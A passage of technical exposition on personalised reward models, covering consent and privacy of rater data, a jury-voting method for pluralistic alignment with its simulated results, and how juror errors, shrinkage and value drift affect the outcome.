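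Consent is harder to withdraw once a model has learned from a person's data. A developer can delete that person's questionnaire, written profile or individual weights, but this doesn't change the scoring functions or embedding components that everyone shares, which the person's choices also helped to shape. Removing names isn't enough to protect privacy either, because a rare combination of demographic details can identify someone.

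### Personal reward models as members of a jury

Personal reward models can also help choose one response for a whole group. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a three-stage method that uses them as a jury to vote on what an AI should say, and replaces jurors as society's values change.

1. The developer learns shared scoring functions and personal weights from many people's choices, as in LoRe but with negative weights allowed.
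2. For each request, a language model writes several different responses. Each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. Later, new participants answer a small selection of the original questions. The developer keeps the scoring functions fixed, fits weights for the new people and adds them to the pool of jurors.

The third stage requires few resources because each new juror needs only a few weights. Voting also exposes a value judgment that a pooled reward model hides, namely how to combine raters' preferences. As described earlier, pooling amounts to a Borda count when data are plentiful. A jury can use any voting rule, and anyone with access to the ballots can see how a response won.

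Freedman's proof of concept used simulated people and replaced learned scoring functions with six moral concerns from a psychology questionnaire, including care, equality and respect for authority. Freedman chose by hand how much weight simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries gave each concern. Each simulated person made 20 noisy choices between answers on subjects such as blasphemy and divorce, and the method estimated their weights from those choices. On three new questions, the estimated weights ranked pairs of answers the same way as the true weights 86% to 91% of the time.

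Juries of 30 voted on three questions, about women's rights, marriage and witchcraft, each with ten possible answers. Four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from the same century, but on only one of the three questions when the jurors came equally from three centuries.

On women's rights, the winning answer depended on the voting rule. Under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first places, the mixed jury usually rejected equal rights on religious grounds. Under Copeland's method, which favours the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests, it usually supported giving women the vote in gradual steps. The result also depended on the jury's makeup, since each of these answers won in only about two thirds of 200 random juries. The history in the experiment is invented, and Freedman notes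 that the winners within a single century largely follow from the weights chosen for that century. The results demonstrate how the method works but don't show that it can represent real people.

### What mistakes in individual models do to a vote

If different jurors' models make unrelated mistakes, the mistakes partly cancel. Suppose that 60% of jurors prefer answer A to answer B, and that each model predicts its own person's preference correctly 70% of the time. The expected share of ballots for A is then

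0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

A is still ahead, but its lead has fallen from 20 points to 8. B would win about a quarter of the time with 30 jurors, 18 of whom prefer A. With 300 jurors in the same proportions, A would win about 93% of the time. A jury can reach the right result even when many individual ballots are wrong. Similarly, the simulated raters in *PRISM-X* roughly reproduced the population's preferences but often got individuals' preferences wrong.

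Adding jurors doesn't correct mistakes that they all share. If the scoring functions all reward confident wording over accuracy, every juror's ballot will contain the same error. Freedman suggests that a varied jury should be harder for an AI to exploit than a single reward model, but that depends on the jurors having different weaknesses, which is doubtful when they share the same scoring functions.

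Shrinkage can also remove minority preferences from the jury. In the earlier PRISM calculation, it left almost no raters with a predicted preference for shorter responses, even if about 9% of them prefer shorter responses. In a jury, the models of those raters would vote with the majority, so the jurors would be more alike than the people they represent.

Freedman derives a limit on how far a jury's values can drift from the population's. Suppose the jury contains everyone recruited in the last m rounds, and the population's values move by at most d between rounds. The distance between the jury's values and the population's is then at most

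average error in jurors' weights + sampling error + (m − 1)d / 2

The last term arises because some jurors joined several rounds ago. With five rounds, it is 2d. Keeping more rounds gives a larger jury, which reduces sampling error, but it also makes the jurors' values more out of date. The first term is an average over jurors, so it doesn't shrink as the jury grows.

This limit doesn't account for preferences that the existing scoring functions can't capture, because it defines a person's true weights as the best description of that person those functions allow. If a later generation cares about something the functions don't measure, the jury could fail to reflect it at all while the calculated distance stayed small. New weights can't fix this, so the developer would have to learn new functions from new choices.

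Freedman warns that a jury could look democratic while giving unrepresentative results, since someone has to choose the jurors, the questions and the voting rule. The people whose preferences are modelled also need a say in how a developer uses the models. Someone who agreed to rate chatbot answers hasn't agreed to have a model vote in their name on questions they never saw. A developer could show people a sample of their model's votes and let them correct or withdraw the model, which would also show how often it misrepresents their views.
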